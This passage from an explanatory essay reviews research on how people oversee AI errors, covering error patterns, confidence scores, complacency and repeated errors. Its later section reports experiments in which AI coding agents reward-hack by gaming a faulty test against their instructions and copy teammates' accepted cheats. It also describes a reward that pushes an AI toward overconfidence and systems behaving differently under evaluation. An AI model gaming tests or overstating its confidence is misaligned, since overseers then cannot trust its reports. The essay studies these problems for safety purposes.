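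The bids seem to confirm that people react too little to evidence. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25 cents, so the bids should have fallen by about 20 cents between one error and five. They fell by six. (Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool, so they may not have expected the same success rate they had just seen.)

However, these averages can't show whether people relied on the tool appropriately. Someone who had learned that it failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave their average bid unchanged. The experiment also compared two clear patterns of error with each other, rather than with random errors.

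Anthis and colleagues suggest separating two properties that studies often mix up: alignment, or whether the error boundary is where the user expected it, and clarity, or how sure the user is of where it lies. Calculators are much better than people at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but everyone knows this, so they are easy to rely on. The researchers propose an experiment in which some error patterns would be hard to notice or completely random. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) also addresses how different error patterns affect human-AI teams, and notes that little earlier research had compared them.

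### Telling people the pattern

Overseers can be told about some of an AI's error patterns instead of having to discover them all. Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) showed in three experiments that people can work better with an AI when told how it performs on particular groups of cases.

Results with language models have been less consistent. Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 tended to fail on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, but the training didn't make their final answers more accurate. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may know that the AI will probably get a question wrong but still be unable to answer it.

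Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could tell when to use an AI. Twenty participants judged whether to use it for each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large (a Cohen's d of 0.88). But the study had no comparison group that repeated the questions without studying the descriptions, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

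The teaching also made some judgements much worse. Participants' accuracy in anticipating the model's failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. Overseers can apply a pattern too broadly whether they learn it from a description or from experience.

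Better models may also have fewer error patterns to teach overseers. The researchers sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. An overseer who knew GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would still have no warning of nearly 89% of its errors. A lower cut-off would reveal more patterns, but the overseer would have to check more correct answers.

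Some AI systems' errors may follow no simple pattern. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, trained an AI to play the arcade game Amidar. It played well and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, but its score collapsed when they made small changes to the game, such as marking part of the board as already visited. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general rule to explain.

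Researchers had people play the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI that had deliberate weaknesses. One version failed whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players could choose when to use the AI. The researchers found no significant evidence that players learned its weaknesses from experience alone, but after detailed explanations, they understood the AI better and scored higher. Some used their own soldiers to lure enemies out of the bottom left so that the AI wouldn't fail. Experiments that only let people accept or override an answer can't measure this benefit of predictability.

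Some players rejected correct explanations of the AI's failures because no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may sometimes make a better teammate. That agrees with the theoretical case for a less accurate teammate, but they didn't test such an AI against a more capable one.

### From games to long tasks

The assembly-line game is quite similar to some real uses of AI. Biswas and colleagues point out that programmers accept or ignore short code suggestions, and writers do the same with suggested sentences. Both make many similar decisions a day and can often see quickly whether a suggestion was good, so they should be able to learn simple error patterns much as the players did.

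An overseer whose agent works for hours on each task gets far fewer chances to learn the pattern of its errors. In 45 rounds with a version of Marvin that was wrong 20% of the time, a worker would see about nine errors. If an overseer gives an agent five long tasks a week and it fails on one in 20, she would need about 36 weeks to see nine failures, even if she noticed every one. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

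Long tasks also have no short list of visible features like colour, shape and size. Adding a few features lowered scores in the game, and one request to fix a large piece of software can differ from the next in hundreds of ways. Current agents also vary from run to run, which makes them more like the version of Marvin that made stray errors, whose error pattern people hardly learned.

The result of a long task is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. An agent might complete nine steps correctly and make a mistake in the tenth, so the overseer needs to know which part of the work to check. None of these experiments tested whether people can learn this. The closest thing to checking in the assembly-line game was the "compute" button, which was instant and never wrong.

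These differences make it harder for an overseer to learn patterns from experience, so a pattern nobody told her about would probably help her less than the games suggest. Incompatible updates are likely to do more harm when tasks are long, since she would take longer to discover that the errors now occurred in different cases.

Developers can find patterns in an agent's errors more easily than overseers can, because they can test it thousands of times before each release. The most useful patterns to share are those an overseer can recognise before the agent starts work. For example, Fadurudeen's severe-weather assistant gave false reassurance only when it had no alert data, which an overseer could learn from one sentence.

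## Does calibrated confidence help people oversee AI?

An overseer who can't learn the pattern of an AI's errors could look at a confidence score on each answer. For the score to help her, it must be calibrated and must separate right answers from wrong ones. She must also understand it well enough to act on it, and it must add to what she already knows. A score can meet the other conditions and still add nothing to what she knows. For example, if an AI has low confidence only on blurred receipts, and the overseer already checks every blurred receipt, its scores won't change what she does.

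### Confidence that is too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right on 70% of the photos for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Each group had 42 people, who practised on ten photos and then judged 30 more without learning the right answers.

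| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

(The middle row looks high, probably because it includes photos where the person had already chosen the AI's answer.)

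People lost about 40% of the benefit of having the AI when its confidence was ten points too high or too low, a difference of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as such. Most thought its confidence was about right.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during the practice photos. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but their results hardly improved. Those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers (31.6%) but also more often failed to switch to its right ones (80.4%). Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points in the first experiment.

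These participants had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. In principle, they could have subtracted ten points from each confidence score and relied on the AI as before. The warning may have made that harder, because its example described an AI that reported 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

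Li and colleagues varied only the average confidence and did not require confidence scores to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to discrimination. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, along with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% alone. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Everyone saw eight calibrated cases, seven miscalibrated ones and five with medium confidence.

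After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated cases and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. They seem to have followed the labels in both kinds of case. Over the whole session, the high and low labels matched the AI's correctness on only 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance, but nobody told the participants this.

People rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the difference in calibration. However, each kind of advice came with its own fixed set of puzzles, so differences between the puzzles could explain that small gap and some of the gap in accuracy. The confidence label had a larger effect on the ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

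Feedback may not be enough to protect people from poor confidence scores. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people classify 192 distorted pictures each and showed them the right answer every time. Displaying the AI's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate of three AI systems, but lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. That system's confidence was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy.

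An AI's confidence can still help people when some of it is misleading. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000, and told them after each decision whether they were right. People without an AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw the answers of an AI that was 80% accurate scored 79.0%, and those who also saw its confidence scored 82.5%, better than the AI alone. Another group scored 81.5% when shown how accurate the AI was on similar individuals, which is close to being told its error boundary.

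The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the answers, those who also saw the AI's confidence accepted more of the high-confidence errors but fewer of the low-confidence ones. They also accepted more of the right answers, so they did better overall.

### Fit with the overseer's own judgement

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be hard to use if it fits badly with the overseer's own confidence, according to *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). Suppose an AI gives 100 expense claims a 20% chance of being fraudulent and another 100 a 40% chance, and both figures are correct. Before seeing the scores, the overseer looks at each claim and finds half of them suspicious.

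| | AI says 20% | AI says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| She is suspicious | 16 of 20 fraudulent (80%) | 36 of 80 fraudulent (45%) |
| She is not suspicious | 4 of 80 fraudulent (5%) | 4 of 20 fraudulent (20%) |
| All claims | 20 of 100 fraudulent | 40 of 100 fraudulent |

This could happen if untidy paperwork raises both the AI's score and her suspicion. When the paperwork is tidy and she is suspicious anyway, she usually has a better reason.

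If she wants to reject the claims that are more likely than not to be fraudulent, she should reject only the 20 suspicious claims with the lower score, which would give 152 right decisions out of 200. But few people would treat a higher fraud score as reassuring. If neither a higher score nor stronger suspicion ever makes her less likely to reject a claim, the best she can do is reject every suspicious claim. She then makes 144 right decisions, the same number as without the AI.

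Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure this problem with the maximum alignment error:

max [P(Y = 1 | *a*, *h*) − P(Y = 1 | *a*′, *h*′)], where *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′.

Here Y = 1 means that the claim is fraudulent, *a* is the AI's score and *h* is the overseer's own confidence that the claim is fraudulent. The formula gives the largest drop in the true chance of fraud when *a*, *h* or both rise. In the example, this is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. If there were no such drops, she could safely treat higher scores as stronger evidence of fraud.

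They propose multicalibration as a remedy, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the overseer's confidence. The four groups of claims would then have scores of 80%, 45%, 20% and 5%, and she could reject everything above 50%. To do this, a developer would have to record her opinion of each claim before showing her the AI's.

The researchers tested the argument with a card game and 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability of red and could change the guess. Three groups of about 100 players each had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers biased which cards some of the groups saw. In the group with the worst alignment, players saw too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's probability suggested, and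 too many when it had less. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, and 0.10 and 0.06 in the other two.

When a player's first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-fit groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-fit group. The researchers also used data from 302 players to recalibrate the AI for a fourth group, which saw cards with the same bias as the worst-fit group. This reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players made the best guess only about two percentage points more often.

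The result supports the claim that calibration alone isn't enough, but it doesn't fully support the explanation. In theory, poor fit limits how well people can do if they treat higher confidence as stronger evidence. In this game that limit was almost the same for every group, so it can't explain most of the difference between them. The groups also saw different cards, so some players' mistakes may have been easier to correct.

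### A probability or plain advice?

An AI could also leave out the number and tell the overseer what to do. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared these approaches in a cost-loss game with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens, or take the risk. Avoiding it cost 25 tokens for half the students and 75 for the rest. All the students knew that the chance of a loss averaged 50% over the game. Some received no other information. Others saw the exact probability for each round, a recommendation, or both.

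With no forecast for the round, the best choice is to pay if the price is 25 and take the risk if it is 75. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action. They call the opposite choice the siren action, and it is best only when that round's forecast justifies it. The table shows how often students made the best choice.

| Information | Status quo best (cost 25 / 75) | Siren best (cost 25 / 75) |
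|---|---|---|
| None | 70% / 77% | 28% / 22% |
| Probability | 78% / 81% | 94% / 88% |
| Recommendation | 87% / 86% | 68% / 62% |
| Both | 83% / 83% | 91% / 82% |

Recommendations were better at keeping students to the status quo action, probably because they didn't have to weigh up the odds themselves. Probabilities were much better at getting them to depart from it, and false alarms seem to be the main reason. After forecasts that turned out wrong, students fell back on what they would have done anyway, so they followed fewer siren forecasts but no fewer status quo ones. Each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds of taking the siren action when it was best by about 7% if students could see probabilities, and by about 10% if they saw only recommendations. (General experience with the game pushed the other way.)

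Giving students both the recommendation and the probability produced most of the gains, because the recommendation made the choice simpler and the probability showed them that good advice would sometimes turn out badly. In each case, the combination did about as well as whichever message worked better alone, and the differences were not statistically significant. In a follow-up with 118 students, explaining how the recommendation was worked out had no clear effect on their choices, but adding the probability again made them more likely to choose the siren when it was the best option. In the road-salting experiment, people also made better decisions when they saw a probability as well as advice.

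For an overseer who normally accepts an AI's answers, "check this one" is like a siren message. Adding "30% chance of an error" should make her slower to start ignoring such warnings after checks that find nothing wrong. The game may even understate the value of giving a probability, because everyone in a group faced the same known costs, so one recommendation suited them all.

### When a language model states its confidence

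The probabilities in that game were exactly right, which is seldom true of a language model's confidence. Most users see that confidence only as a phrase or number in the model's reply. The model generates this text like any other, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that such statements may be learned rhetoric, and that people may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good on average.

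*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a test in which each model answered a question, stated its confidence, and later had to either give that answer to a user or abstain. In four models that don't reason step by step, stated confidence predicted this choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The same gap appeared in four reasoning models, on tests ranging from multiple choice to very hard open questions.

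Stated confidence therefore makes the AI more predictable, but an overseer most needs to know whether an answer is right, and the score is a better guide to whether the model will go ahead with it. If a product already withholds the answers on which its model abstains, most of the answers she sees will have high scores, so the scores will help her less in telling right answers from wrong ones. Still, in the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, stated confidence usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though only slightly for one recent model.

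Training may also make models sound too sure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a suggestion that preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers people rate highly, contributes to this because people prefer answers that sound certain. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, especially when the explanations are long. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better and could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence can therefore help people judge a model's answers if it matches an internal confidence that is a good guide to accuracy.

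A model that is well calibrated on general questions may be poorly calibrated on specialised work, so a law firm, for example, would need to test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the kinds of documents the firm handles, and repeat the test after each update.

### Scores that people misread or ignore

One objection to confidence scores is that people read the same number differently. Fregosi and colleagues used labels instead of percentages partly because 75% had counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another. *Calibrated Coarsening* proposes merging an AI's scores into a few levels at carefully chosen thresholds. A programmer who should review any change with more than a 5% chance of a bug needs only two labels, one for changes above 5% and one for those below. But these labels would be of little use to a colleague whose threshold is 20%.

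A more controversial answer is to exaggerate the AI's confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports that people can perform better when an AI appears more confident than it is, even if its true confidence is well calibrated. Fregosi and colleagues reply that this is risky when people can't tell that the confidence is wrong, and in the city-photo experiment an overconfident AI did reduce people's gains. Both results could be right, because exaggeration should help people who give the AI too little weight and harm those who already give it enough. A developer would have to know which kind of user it had. Merging scores into levels seems safer, since it doesn't show anyone a false number.

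People may also disregard an AI's confidence altogether. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. An AI scored each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and people answered on the same scale. The more confident the AI was, the further people's answers were from its score, especially when it judged an account to be a lie. With an AI that was 89% accurate, people distinguished true accounts from false ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

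The scale could produce part of this pattern. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered near zero would also be further from its confident judgements than from its hesitant ones. The experiment shows that people gave a good AI too little weight, but it doesn't show that high confidence made them less willing to follow it. They didn't ignore the AI completely, because people whose AI was only 54% accurate scored just 0.57.

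Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. Better confidence scores won't remove that reluctance, which is sometimes justified. If a false accusation does much more harm than a missed lie, an overseer is right to demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

### Hedging to look calibrated

Suppose an AI can sort its answers into two equal groups, one right 95% of the time and the other 45%, so that it is right 70% of the time overall. If it hedged by saying "70%" every time, it would still be perfectly calibrated, so a developer who rewards only calibration doesn't discourage hedging.

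A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, does discourage it. The expected scores, where lower is better, are:

- Saying 70% every time: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- Saying 95% or 45%: ½(0.95 × 0.05) + ½(0.45 × 0.55) = 0.1475

But the rule rewards an AI only for reporting the information it has. If the AI can't tell the two groups apart, 70% is the honest answer and gets the best available score, even if it helps the overseer very little.

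Other rewards can also undo the effect. Suppose people rate confident answers more highly, so training adds a bonus of *k* times the stated confidence *p*. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

*kp* − (*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *p* = *q* + *k*/2. With *k* = 0.2, the AI does best by saying 80% when its chance of being right is 70%. That is the same overconfidence that misled people in the city-photo experiment.

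If a developer scores only the confidence, the AI could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for each right answer fixes this. If the AI states its confidence honestly and its answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

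A scoring rule works only on answers that someone checks. If overseers check only the low-confidence answers, the developer's records will miss most of the confident errors, which are the ones people are most likely to accept. Someone also needs to check a random sample of the confident answers.

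## Can predictable behaviour make oversight worse?

People who expect an automated system to work may stop watching it closely. Researchers call this complacency. In the first experiments to measure its effect on performance, a steadier system made complacency worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch.

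The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the variable-reliability group.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute period contained 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, so the constant and variable routines missed the same number on average. After the fourth period, people with the variable routine caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low in the constant group. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant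 group then improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

The accuracy of the constant routine made no significant difference. People were as inattentive with a routine that always missed seven malfunctions in 16 as with one that always missed two, so frequent errors were not enough to keep them alert. The researchers had expected constancy to matter because the psychologist Ellen Langer argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and keep that view if its behaviour stays the same.

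The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency occurs when other work competes for a person's attention. It found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in which people follow an imperfect aid's wrong advice or miss problems it fails to flag.

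These results are a serious objection to steady reliability but a weaker one to predictable errors. Participants with the constant routine could learn how often it failed, but not when to check it, because the malfunctions came at unpredictable times. The second expense assistant's overseer has the same problem. The experiments did not test a system like the first assistant, whose overseer knows exactly where to look for errors.

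They also don't show that a developer should make an AI less reliable to keep people alert. If an attentive person catches 80% of the malfunctions that the low-reliability routine misses, the person and the routine together catch 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 14.6 out of 16. With the high-reliability routine, a person would need to catch only 30% of the missed malfunctions to reach the same total (14 + 0.3 × 2). In this example, the less reliable routine leads to more catches only if complacency lowers the person's detection rate with the more reliable one below 30%.

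### When errors are rare

Greater accuracy may also make oversight harder, because people searching for targets find a smaller share of them when they are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports this for targets present in 2% of cases compared with 50%. People also give up sooner and look at fewer objects when targets are rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. If the same holds for people checking AI output, each remaining error becomes harder to catch as the AI improves, whether or not its errors are predictable.

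Checking rare errors is also hard to reward. Suppose an employer can see only whether the final result is right, and pays an overseer *w* for each right result. If the AI is wrong with probability *e*, an overseer who checks nothing earns (1 − *e*)*w* on average. One who checks everything, at an effort worth *c* per task, earns *w* − *c*. Checking is therefore in her interest only if

*w* > *c*/*e*.

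Suppose an employer encourages an overseer to check an AI's work by paying them for every task that turns out right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the payment has to be worth more to the overseer than the effort of ten checks. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the payment has to be worth more than the effort of 1,000 checks.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Even where a person and an AI would do best together, a rational manager may delay adopting a better AI, drop the oversight, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Their work supports choosing an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because oversight then costs less. The first expense assistant's overseer finds an error in every claim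 she opens, so she has little reason to lose interest. But she has stopped opening domestic claims, so she won't notice if the assistant starts getting those wrong.

### When an answer contradicts itself

An AI's inconsistencies might help its overseer notice its errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. When people noticed a contradiction, they often asked further questions. One participant saw ChatGPT give two different years for Tesla's first car, asked about the details three more times and reached the right answer.

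The researchers then registered an analysis plan and ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, but participants weren't told which. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

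Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful. When answers had no explanation, adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and reduced agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Most participants never clicked a link.

The researchers found unintended contradictions in three of the 12 explanations they had generated for wrong answers. The table shows what people did when Theta was wrong.

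| Theta's wrong answer came with | People agreed with it | People answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent explanation | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| An explanation that contradicted itself | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| No explanation | 73.2% | 26.8% |

A visible contradiction helped, mainly by cancelling the explanation's persuasive effect. People did only slightly better than with no explanation, and about 70% still accepted an answer that contradicted itself.

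These contradictions were also unusually helpful. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. The other two explanations also contained facts that disproved the answer given, so a careful reader could work out the right one. An AI that gave two different dates would be less helpful. Since the contradictions came from only three questions, differences between the questions could explain some of the effect.

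Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) built on this experiment in a study of 604 people, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. Those who first watched a short video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers, so a simple message may help people take contradictions more seriously.

Kim and colleagues could not measure how contradictions affect people's acceptance of right answers, because none of their explanations for right answers contained one. A rough calculation suggests that contradictions could easily do more harm than good. Suppose an AI gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with contradictions in a quarter of the wrong ones. If a contradiction lowers acceptance by 13.6 percentage points, as it did in the experiment, people will reject three or four more wrong answers. But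 if contradictions also appear in just 5% of the right answers, and lower acceptance by the same amount, people will reject about six more right ones. The increases in rejected right and wrong answers are equal when contradictions appear in about 2.8% of right answers.

Rejecting a right answer may do less harm than accepting a wrong one, particularly if the overseer then checks the answer. But contradictions help the overseer only if they are much more common in wrong answers than in right ones. An AI that contradicted itself at random would just give the overseer more to check.

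### Random errors and steady errors

An overseer can also look for contradictions by running the same task twice. The steady agent from the earlier example always fails the same ten tasks in 100, while the variable agent has a 10% chance of failing any of them. Suppose the overseer runs each agent twice and checks every task on which the two results differ. (The table assumes that the variable agent's runs are independent and that two wrong results on the same task look the same.)

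| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first run of 100 tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks to check because the results differ | 0 | 18 |
| Errors found by checking them | 0 | 9 |
| Errors left | 10 | 1 |

The variable agent is much safer when the overseer knows nothing about either agent, because she can find nine of its ten errors with a second run and 18 checks. But if she learns that the steady agent fails on foreign-currency claims, she can find all ten of its errors with ten checks and no second run, which makes it the safer agent.

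In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in language models. They called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in 15 further attempts. In the two model families they compared, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The largest model had 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the pattern may not hold for today's leading models.

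A common way to detect a model's errors is to measure how much its answers vary between attempts. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, this method separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88. For self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across attempts, the area was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Methods that used the model's own probabilities or internal calculations also did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones.

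People can make the same mistake. In a study by Kim and colleagues, some participants became more confident in an answer after ChatGPT repeated it several times. Repetition is good evidence against a random error, but it is no evidence against an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

A second AI can help detect errors that the first AI repeats from run to run. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues detected self-consistent errors noticeably better when they added evidence from another model's internal calculations. However, Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. An overseer who uses one AI to check another should therefore measure how often both fail on the same question.

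### A consistently wrong goal

The most worrying systematic error would come from an AI that competently pursued a goal its developers did not intend. Hägele and colleagues, who measure systematic error (bias) separately from random error, distinguish two sources of bias. An AI may depart from the objective its developers trained it on, or that objective may differ from what they wanted. The researchers worry that the second source could come to dominate as AI becomes more capable.

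Errors in a consistent direction add up, while random ones partly cancel. If an AI that handles payments makes 100 random errors of £10, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the total will typically be out by about £100 (£10 × √100). If it overpays by £10 every time, the total will be out by £1,000.

One reply is that a consistently wrong goal is also easier to identify and fix than random failures, which have no single cause. An accountant is more likely to notice a missing £1,000 than a missing £100, and can then look for what the overpayments have in common. Once developers know the AI's goal, they can predict where else it will go wrong and test whether a correction has worked.

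The reply is sound when someone measures the quantity that the wrong goal affects and knows what it should be. This is harder in work such as research, where nobody has a reliable total to compare against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an AI trained on systematically flawed human judgements will make systematic errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. For example, if the people who rate an AI's experiments overlook weak control groups, training may teach the AI to produce weak control groups, which the same people will then approve. Consistency would help an outsider with different blind spots notice the problem, but it would not help those reviewers.

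### Does consistency in tests carry over to use?

An overseer who relies on test results also needs the AI to behave the same way at work, but a system may behave differently during an evaluation. Ordinary changes in its surroundings can also affect its behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on what happens when AI agents see one another's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

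Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with tests or write code to suit particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping and reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

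When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but other models behaved similarly. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record had no accepted cheat and 86% when it had one. The figures for gpt-5.6-terra were 17% and 58%.

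A consistency score could fail to show this reversal at all. If the outcome is cheating and every problem has the same rate, the formula from the agent tests, (2*p* − 1)², gives 0.74 when 7% of agents cheat and 0.77 when 94% do. The agents are about equally consistent in both settings, although most don't cheat in the first and most do in the second. An overseer who had tested the agents only one at a time would have a precise but badly wrong expectation of how they would behave in a team.

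Very small changes shifted the agents' behaviour. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do so. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their record was empty and they weren't told this.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Prior acceptance had a larger effect. After a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. An automatic check assigned these labels. If a human overseer's approvals had the same effect, one careless approval could lead to many more errors, so complacency would do more harm with a team of agents than with a single one.

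Some behaviour did carry over. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so results from one setting may not show which models will resist in another. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often agents copy cheats in ordinary use. Still, they give developers good reason to test agents with the shared files, messages and approvals the agents will see at work.

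### Planting errors

Airports already have a way to keep people looking for rare problems. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags. The software shows screeners more threats and tells them how well they are doing. According to Becker and colleagues, US screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

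Becker and colleagues tested the principle with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among 11 L-like shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials, and the students got no feedback on them. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either in one block or scattered among the others, helped the students find more of the T's in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

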